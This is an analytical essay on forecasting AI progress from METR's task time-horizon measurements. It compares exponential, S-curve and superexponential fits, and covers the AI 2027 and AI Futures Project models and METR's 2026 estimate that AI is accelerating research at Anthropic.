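That date implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. The curve must have passed through roughly 100 minutes in early June, so its ceiling was about 200 minutes.

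Anthropic released Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the dataset. METR plotted it in December 2025 at 289 minutes, well above the 200-minute ceiling, although its confidence interval included 200. METR added Opus 4.6 to the plot on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper. Cotra gives its interval a lower bound of 5.3 hours, which is also above the ceiling. Part of the gap comes from METR's change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it only to 310 minutes. By November, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly complete tasks that take a person a working week, which is 12 times the original ceiling.

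The curve had matched the existing data very closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But it had three adjustable numbers where METR's line has two, and METR had not tried to minimize errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues also fitted a two-part exponential that was flexible enough to reproduce METR's curve exactly, yet its mean squared error was more than eight times as large as that curve's. They had fitted it to the models' successes and failures, not to minimize errors in minutes. The errors therefore depend at least as much on what each method minimized as on the shape of the curve.

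The paper's more interesting model has two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The idea is that larger models and more data drove progress until they became too expensive, and that reasoning models then started a second wave. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This model's projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

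To support the idea, Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a product of k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. Before the first inflection point, every factor grows exponentially, so the product does too, at k times the rate of a single factor. Each factor then stops growing exponentially at its own inflection point, and the product levels off after the last one. They describe this as exponential progress until the final inflection point, though they note that the rate declines along the way.

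With four factors, the doubling time becomes a third longer after the first inflection point, twice as long as it was originally after the second, and four times as long after the third. On a logarithmic scale, the line would bend downward long before the plateau, but METR's has bent upward, so the theorem does not describe METR's data well.

The two-part model avoids this problem because of the 1 in its formula. The reasoning term has no effect until reasoning models appear, and then it adds new growth. If a new technology of this kind arrived every few years, the result would be a series of steps that looked like a straight line over a long period and kept rising until the technologies stopped arriving. Kurzweil made much the same argument about the succession from relays to integrated circuits. On this view, the future of the trend depends on whether researchers find another improvement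 as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues accept that fitting a curve to the data cannot determine whether they will.

The two-part model's forecast was also too low. METR's seven-month trend, extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives a horizon of about 6 hours in July 2026. If reasoning had completed half of its growth by then, the plateau would be roughly 12 hours, less than a third of a working week. The seven-month trend itself was too low, though by less. Even when extended from Opus 4.5, it gives only 15 hours for early October.

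These failures refute two particular curves, including one with a ceiling of 200 minutes. They are not evidence against an S-curve with a ceiling of 2,000 hours, which would have looked exponential over the whole period. They also don't refute the paper's main claim that a good fit to an exponential does not show that growth will stay exponential. Ge and colleagues presented the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and recommended testing both curves on later models.

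### Four curves that fit equally well

METR found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. It rejected the logistic curve because the trend showed no slowing. That is good evidence against a low ceiling but weak evidence against a high one, since the table above shows that a ceiling 20 times the current horizon would not yet visibly slow the trend. The comparison with the hyperbola also predates most of the recent fast growth, and curves that sped up did better in Epoch AI's later test on held-out data.

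Jonas Moss tested the question directly in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He combined METR's two steps, estimating horizons and fitting a trend, in a single statistical model based on item-response theory. He then tried four shapes for the growth of ability, where ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time horizon:

- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon
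- a quadratic curve, which speeds up
- a power law, which can speed up or slow down
- an S-curve, which levels off

To compare them, Moss estimated how well each would predict results left out of the fit. The four were practically tied, but their forecasts were far apart:

| Shape of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
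| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The ranges are 95% intervals, which Moss considers too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. The straight line and the quadratic curve give dates 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon, a level he took from a forecast of when AI could automate programming.

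He also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a specific date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it by ruling out those that fit the data poorly. Here, the range of dates hardly changed, so the data contained practically no information about when this might happen.

The power law was more informative because its best fit had growth speeding up. This is evidence against growth that has been gradually slowing all along, but not against growth that levels off later, since the S-curve fitted just as well.

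A METR researcher objected that Moss had used only models from 2023 onward, and guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. When Moss added the earlier models, the differences in fit among the four shapes became even smaller. The longer record had a visible kink, which no single smooth curve followed well.

Results from later models should distinguish between these curves. At the pace reported in November 2026, the horizon would reach a month around May 2027, more than a year before the straight line's central date and near the early end of the ranges for the two accelerating curves. That would also rule out the S-curve. The comparison is approximate because METR has changed its tasks again since Moss's analysis.

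### Whether the slope changed in 2024

If growth sped up in 2024, a forecaster should extend the new slope. If the recent models happen to lie above an unchanged trend, the old slope is the better guide. The doubling time that METR calculates depends heavily on the starting date:

| Models since | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
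| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of the reason is that horizons had barely grown for a year. On the newer tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had one of about 5 minutes in May 2024. A line that starts in 2023 includes this slow stretch, which makes it less steep than a line that starts at the end of the stretch in 2024. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled six times in 560 days, or once every 93 days. Anyone who chooses the starting date after looking at the plot can pick a low point and get a steep slope even if the underlying pace never changed.

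The early evidence that the trend had changed was thin. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), but they had little confidence in the slope since 2024 because it was based on seven models. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of 8 hours by then, but GPT-5 had reached little more than two. He concluded that progress was probably only somewhat faster than before.

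Extending the earlier trend helps show whether the fast growth only made up for the slow stretch. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from GPT-2's 2 seconds to GPT-4's 5.4 minutes in 49 months, doubling every 203 days. At that rate, it would have reached 2 hours 37 minutes by late November 2025. Opus 4.5's measured horizon on the same tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the bottom of its interval was 1 hour 50 minutes, so a return to the old trend was still a possible explanation at the end of 2025. For early October 2026, the old trend gives less than 8 hours, a fifth of the working week reported for the newest models. METR's new tasks could account for some of that gap, but when METR revised its tasks in January, no model's horizon changed by more than a factor of 2.4.

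Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI, which suggests another explanation for the faster growth since 2024. Leading models moved through that range in 2024, so their horizons could have risen quickly without unusually fast progress. The timing partly supports this. Between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, the horizon doubled every 80 days. From there to Opus 4.5, it doubled every 113 days. The newest reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The similar difficulty of these tasks may therefore explain why the doubling time since 2024 was as low as 89 days, but even after models passed that range, growth remained much faster than one doubling every 196 days.

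The trend also depends on the success threshold. Readers of the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizons followed a less dramatic path, with little growth after GPT-4, a rapid rise, and then a return to roughly the old slope after o3. METR's figures for two models are consistent with this. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon rose from about 15 minutes to about 42, doubling every six months, while the 50% horizon doubled in less than four. The two had previously grown at almost the same rate. The 50% horizon can grow faster than the 80% horizon only if the newer model's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so that it sometimes completes long tasks but is less reliable on short ones than its 50% horizon would suggest. Some readers suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons, and one reported that a METR employee thought so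 too.

The post acknowledged that growth had sped up but predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer cheaply expand the kind of training that had produced reasoning models. As of November 2026, the 50% horizon showed no such slowdown.

The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic may be a second increase in pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on Epoch AI's index. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the next generation of AI.) Time horizons show no similar increase, because their reported doubling time in late 2026 was close to the 113 days of 2025. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the difference. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October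 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

There is now good evidence that 50% horizons on METR's kind of task have grown faster since 2024, with a doubling time closer to 110 days than to 89. The evidence is much weaker for 80% horizons.

### "All exponentials become S-curves"

The blogger Scott Alexander used the failed logistic fit as his leading example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). He agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, because every process has physical and practical limits, but he objects to people using this fact as a forecast. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines before it stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Someone in the age of propellers could have correctly said that the record must level off somewhere without knowing whether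 jets would come first. Official projections of birth rates and solar power have repeatedly shown the curve bending at the date of the forecast, much like the fits that Sandberg and colleagues describe.

This is a sound reply to someone who offers only the slogan, but not to someone who names a limit and says when growth will reach it. For example, according to the post about time horizons, expanding computing power at the current rate would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. An exponential forecast also makes a claim about timing, because it implicitly assumes that the curve will not bend before the target date.

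Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes a default known as Lindy's law, which is that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The mathematics is short. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's lifetime. If the trend has lasted T years, the probability that it will last at least another s years is

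T / (T + s)

When s = T, this probability is one half. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so in 2026 he gives it even odds of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance (2/9) of ending within two. His seven years "on average" must be the median, because the formula's mean is infinite. The middle half of the distribution runs from 2.3 to 21 years, so the rule is compatible with almost any history. Moore's annual doubling was about six years old when he extended it in 1965, and it lasted roughly another ten. The growth in training compute was between five and six years old when Amodei and Hernandez plotted it, and it slowed almost immediately afterwards.

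The answer depends on when the trend began. In Alexander's own wording, the clock starts at the last time the trend changed shape:

| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, the date he gives for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, his choice | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when horizons began to grow faster | 2 years | 50% |

If growth did speed up in 2024, his rule gives about an even chance that the trend will change again by 2028. This is weak evidence for a plateau, because the change could also be another acceleration.

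The assumption that the present is a random moment is also doubtful. People draw and discuss trend plots when growth has become impressive, which is more likely at some stages of a trend than at others. AI progress is also not a complete mystery, as Alexander acknowledges. Forecasters know roughly what chips and data centres cost. This knowledge was more useful than the age of the trend for forecasting the growth of training compute after 2018, because Carey's estimate of the rising cost had already shown why that growth could not last long.

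Even if the rule correctly predicts how long the trend will last, the total growth depends heavily on the doubling time. Over seven more years, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 8,000 if it doubled every 196 days, and by a factor of about 10 million if it doubled every 110 days.

The rule also applies to people who extend the line. In March 2025, METR's trend was six years old, and the central forecast put month-long tasks a little over four years away. By Lindy's law, the chance that the trend would keep its shape until then was just under 60%. The two-year-wide interval that Kwa and colleagues gave for that date is conditional on the trend keeping its shape.

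## What drives the trend, and models that turn it into a date

Whether time horizons keep doubling depends on what has been making them double. AI companies have been using more computing power, finding better training methods and giving their models more practice on long tasks. AI systems also now do part of the research.

### What could sustain the trend or end it

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows only 2.5-fold. Those rates cannot continue together for long. If the world's stock of chips grows as fast as sales, the share used by the largest training run doubles every year. At that rate, a share of 1% would reach 100% in less than seven years. Companies can spread a run over more months, but they also need chips to serve customers and test new ideas.

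Revenue pays for some of those chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covers. Much of this speed-up comes from combining OpenAI, whose revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, with Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing tenfold. If a company with 90% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and one with 10% grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Total growth can approach tenfold only if Anthropic keeps growing tenfold as it comes to earn most of the revenue.

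Better methods arrive less regularly. Epoch AI attributes the recent acceleration to a single innovation, reasoning models, so the faster pace may not last without another.

The philosopher Toby Ord has shown that a simple model fits METR's data reasonably well. The model treats a task as a series of steps, each with the same chance λ of a fatal mistake. The chance of completing n steps is then (1 − λ)^n, which falls to one half at about n = 0.69/λ. An agent that fails at 2% of steps has an even chance of completing a 34-step task, and one that fails at 1% has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), so an exponentially growing horizon corresponds to an exponentially shrinking failure rate.

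Growth in training data could explain why the failure rate shrinks this way. Suppose the failure rate falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, much as a language model's loss does in the scaling laws. Then exponential growth in data produces exponential growth in horizons, and when data growth slows, horizon growth slows too. Internet text is limited, but companies can generate more data by having models repeatedly attempt verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly. Thomas Kwa pointed out in his January note for METR that any task a program can grade can also become a training exercise.

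The step model predicts that the 50% horizon is always about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The ratio was about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 7 for Claude Opus 4.5. A single failure rate per step therefore seems to describe newer models less well than older ones, though the uncertainty in both horizons is large.

Running agents on longer tasks also costs more. If the computation an agent needs is proportional to the time a human would take, and horizons grow tenfold a year, one attempt at a task as long as the horizon takes ten times as much computation as it did the year before. Training requires many such attempts. Models would have to become much more efficient for the supply of chips to keep up. The time horizon doesn't account for cost, so it could keep rising even after the longest tasks become too expensive for most users.

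AI systems' contribution to research is the only input that better models increase, so it alone could speed up the trend without anyone spending more.

### Why forecast from causes

If a forecast specifies what drives the trend, people can revise it when one of those drivers changes. Suppose time horizons depend on effective compute, the product of training compute and better methods. Training compute grows fivefold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, which adds a factor of 2.8 a year. Effective compute therefore grows 14-fold, or 3.8 doublings a year. If growth in training compute fell to 2.5-fold, effective compute would double 2.8 times a year, and a time horizon that had been doubling every 110 days would then double every 149 days. A forecaster could make this correction as soon as companies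 scaled back their plans, while someone with only a fitted line would have to wait for several low points on the plot.

The standard reply is that causal models add assumptions of their own. This calculation assumes that effective compute alone determines the horizon, that the relationship between the two stays the same, and that methods keep improving at the old rate when compute is scarcer. The last assumption is doubtful, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

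One way to include those experiments is a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research and development (R&D). With C fixed and an exponent of 0.55 on labour, tripling software progress takes 7.4 times as much labour. If the exponent were 0.3, it would take 39 times as much. A forecaster who extends a fitted line can't get this exponent wrong, because the line doesn't use one, but is still assuming that the inputs will keep producing the same result. That assumption is easier to overlook because nobody has written it down.

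### How AI 2027 turned time horizons into a date

The best-known conversion of METR's trend into a date comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. They also published a forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

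One of their two ways of dating this milestone, the time-horizon extension method, started from METR's 80% horizon, which they took to be 15 minutes. Each forecaster then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years, partly to allow for the differences between METR's tasks and real work, while a colleague chose a month and a half. The forecasters put the current doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. They gave roughly 40% probability each to exponential growth and to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

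With these central values, the time to reach each horizon is:

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 working hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 working hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 million years (2 billion working hours) | 32.9 | 148 months | 44 months |

The forecasters then added some months for the system to become cheap enough, and shortened the wait to allow for AI speeding up research. They ran many simulations, drawing most inputs at random from a range of values each time, and counted how often each date came up.

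The table shows how much the superexponential term matters. With constant doubling, choosing ten years instead of a month and a half adds 28 months. With shrinking doublings, it adds about eight. If T₀ is the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each later one shrinks, the horizon after t months is

h(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

For T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the exponent is −6.58 and the horizon becomes infinite after T₀/α = 45 months. If the model starts in April 2025, this happens in January 2029, so any finite required horizon is reached before then.

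A computational physicist who reviewed the code in mid-2025 made this his main example of what was wrong with the model. The starting horizon also has little effect on the most likely date. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which would describe a system with almost no ability, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The most likely date therefore depends mainly on the shape of the model's curve rather than on METR's data.

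He also objected that the model treated α as certain, even though it was one of the most influential numbers. Lowering α from 10% to 5% moves the arrival of a ten-year horizon from 37 months to 51, and raising it to 15% moves it to 28. Every simulation also used the same starting horizon, despite METR's wide confidence intervals. He thought the forecasters should have used the long-run doubling time, because a recent burst of growth may not last.

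The forecasters had given several reasons to expect superexponential growth. One was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, with the delay falling from about seven months for GPT-4 to about one month for xAI's Grok 3. The physicist answered that the shrinking delay counts against superexponential growth. If early models came out long after they were ready and later ones came out almost at once, the dots on the plot are closer together than the real advances were, so progress looks faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

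Another reason was that the step from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as the step from hour-long to week-long ones, because it requires fewer new skills. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9^6 is about a half, so this matches the 10% figure. The physicist was unconvinced, since models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones, but neither side had measurements.

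The best argument for superexponential growth starts from an AI that could do everything people do, however long it took. Its success rate would not fall below half at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible at a definite date, horizons must grow superexponentially at some point before then. Kwa called this a good argument in his note for METR, but it does not establish when the growth rate starts to rise or how sharply. He reported that in a later version of the group's model, changing a single parameter, which sets how the difficulty of each doubling changes, could move the date of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

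Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before the physicist published it. He accepted some of its points but still disagreed about method, and his revised model added uncertainty about α. Later data do not clearly support either side's choice of doubling time. METR's 50% horizon kept doubling about every four months, as the forecasters expected, but AI 2027 used the 80% horizon, which grew more slowly.

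### From task length to research speed

Around the beginning of 2026, the group replaced this method with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses METR's time horizons to set the level of effective compute such a system would need, then simulates how quickly companies will reach that level.

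The model lets readers see which inputs changed a forecast. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR had revised its tasks, new models had stayed on the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Lowering the required horizon removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate, so most of the shift came from the faster trend. But the required horizon was a judgement, and he changed it by a factor of three after seeing one model.

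Kwa's note explains why nobody can look up the right value. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so the measurements don't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because even if an AI needs help half as often, the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Converting a horizon into a speed-up requires data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for results and checking them.

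By August, the group had reached a similar view of its own method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", because it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and forecasters disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend would be. They added two other starting points, companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They preferred uplift. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolated the doubling of uplift minus 1, which would take an uplift of 1.5 to 2, then 3, then 5. Uplift is much closer to what the forecast is about, but is harder to measure than success on a set of tasks.

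Slower growth in the trend's drivers could also push the forecast dates back. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had been slower than the scenario described. They also expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. Automation of research would have to make up for both slowdowns.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

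The first detailed outside evidence about such automation came on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff had studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

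METR found that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate). The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that it may have fallen because the tests understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lewis's objection that newer tests may separate models more sharply applies to this index too.

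Whether a plot shows an acceleration depends largely on whether it includes internal models. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. He adds that the points for unreleased models make this argument hard to defend. A plot of public releases can therefore miss an acceleration inside a company for months.

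METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the faster pace began. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

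Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic's redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help competitors. METR saw more than it could publish, so the conclusions could be better supported than the public evidence suggests, but even with that extra evidence METR was substantially uncertain about the cause.

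This ratio of slopes matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, but the company has told investors only that it "may imminently" do so. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

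### How much faster the researchers must be working

Ajeya Cotra used METR's estimate to work out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. If compute and better methods had contributed equally to past progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If methods had contributed two thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share of the speed-up, Cotra used a range of two to three.

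Cotra assumed that labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, giving each an exponent of one half. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so doubling or tripling the pace takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she raised the figure to about ten. She compares this with giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. That helps much more than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues, because people working in parallel get in each other's way and have to wait for each other.

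Two other pieces of evidence point to a large speed-up, though neither is precise. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff used emoji reactions to report how much faster the latest model made them, and the figure reached twelvefold in October. Anthropic also reported merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this increase that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' productivity, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. For example, if research depended equally on code and on other work, eight times the code would make research 2.8 times as productive. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

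Cotra's simple extrapolation to superintelligence within a year works like the superexponential curve in AI 2027. In both, better models speed up research, which produces the next models sooner. If the pace of research doubled in six months and each further doubling took half as long as the last, the intervals would add up to one year. But the easier ideas run out, so AI's contribution must grow just to hold the present pace, and it would have to grow even faster for the pace to keep doubling this way.

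The economist Karthik Tadepalli first accepted this account and then changed his mind. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, but not compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and Anthropic has probably done this. In Greenblatt's formula, twice the usual R&D compute makes software progress 1.37 times as fast and overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even without help from AI. Tadepalli calculates that, after accounting for this effect, AI contributed less than half of the acceleration.

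He also doubts the staff's reports. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he calculates that making each researcher seven times faster would raise research output by a factor of 7^0.55, or 2.9, and that Anthropic would have to lose 91% of its experimental compute to cancel out the gain. With that speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of that compute, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its best AI models. He thinks few people there would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. By the formula, those answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

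That comparison has limits, because OpenAI's researchers were comparing current models with an earlier model rather than with no AI, and their company may benefit less than Anthropic does. The objection about experimental compute is stronger. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still indirectly responsible for the extra progress. But a forecaster then has to ask how long the company can keep adding chips, which is limited by the growth of chip supply. A forecast based on AI labour alone would leave out that limit.

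### The forecast of November 2026

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. METR's figures give a similar rate of 1.72, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. The group's next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. By November, every author expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

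They compared several methods:

| Method | Forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up from each additional index point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
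| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods share data, so their dates don't independently confirm one another. The methods rely on METR's assessment or on figures from inside Anthropic, and an error in measuring the company's speed-up could shift several of the dates together. Tadepalli doubts the polls behind the last method.

The February date needs particular caution. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the fastest progress, the modelled chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had been less than 4%. To update the model, the group discarded the simulations that missed this speed-up and kept the few that matched. This is the right procedure if the model's structure is sound and only its inputs were uncertain, but when an observation is this surprising, the structure itself may be wrong. In that case, the few remaining simulations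 are a poor guide to what comes next. Requiring them also to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions.

They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's assessment supports this forecast less than it supports the forecast of when an AI researcher will arrive. As Tadepalli argues, the assessment measured progress toward automating AI research, and a superhuman AI researcher might still need slow-to-collect data from other fields. The assessment gives people who already expected that bottleneck little reason to change their minds.

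### A nearer date or a self-sustaining acceleration

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that readers often draw together. He became much more confident that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, because AI was already better at research than he had realized and was improving faster. He became only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without more compute.

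An acceleration can sustain itself only if better models speed up research by more than the work needed for the next improvement grows. If an improvement makes research 20% faster but the next one takes 30% more work, each step takes 8% longer than the last. If the next one takes only 10% more work, each step takes 8% less time. Progress would keep speeding up only in the second case, even if AI did all the research in both.

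Davidson divides this loop into three links. A better model supplies more research labour, the labour raises total research effort, and the effort produces a better model. He found the first link much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in the index had brought a large increase in labour. He became slightly more confident in the third link, because training models to reason had produced more progress for a given amount of effort than he had expected.

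The middle link depends on how far labour can substitute for experiments. Some economists think scarce compute would stop extra labour from helping much. Davidson considers the strong version of that view refuted, because progress roughly doubled while, as he understands it, compute growth did not speed up. Tadepalli's argument weakens this inference, because if Anthropic gave its researchers unusually many chips, its progress is weaker evidence of how they would fare without the extra chips. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Some methods may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers can't discover them without larger training runs.

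He considers a self-sustaining acceleration possible but far from inevitable, and is less confident in it than the AI Futures Project is. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is more than society can handle.

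## Whether benchmark trends describe ordinary work

The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks. Most benchmarks also use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify, as Understanding AI observes. Anyone who uses them to forecast changes in jobs or research has to assume that progress on these tasks carries over to work that nobody designed as a test.

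### What a test task leaves out

In May 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) asked why people still wrote their own emails. Most emails take less than an hour, and models could already write reasonable ones faster than anyone. After looking through emails he had received, Ho concluded that the models mainly lacked context. To follow up on a conversation about a project, a model has to know what people said, and to give feedback on someone's work in Ho's name, it has to know what Ho thinks. Supplying this context might mean recording people's conversations, which would create privacy and security problems.

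The people METR timed lacked the context that regular employees have, which helps explain why outside contractors were much slower than METR's own staff at fixing its software. A model can therefore match the contractors and still be far slower or less reliable than the employee it would replace.

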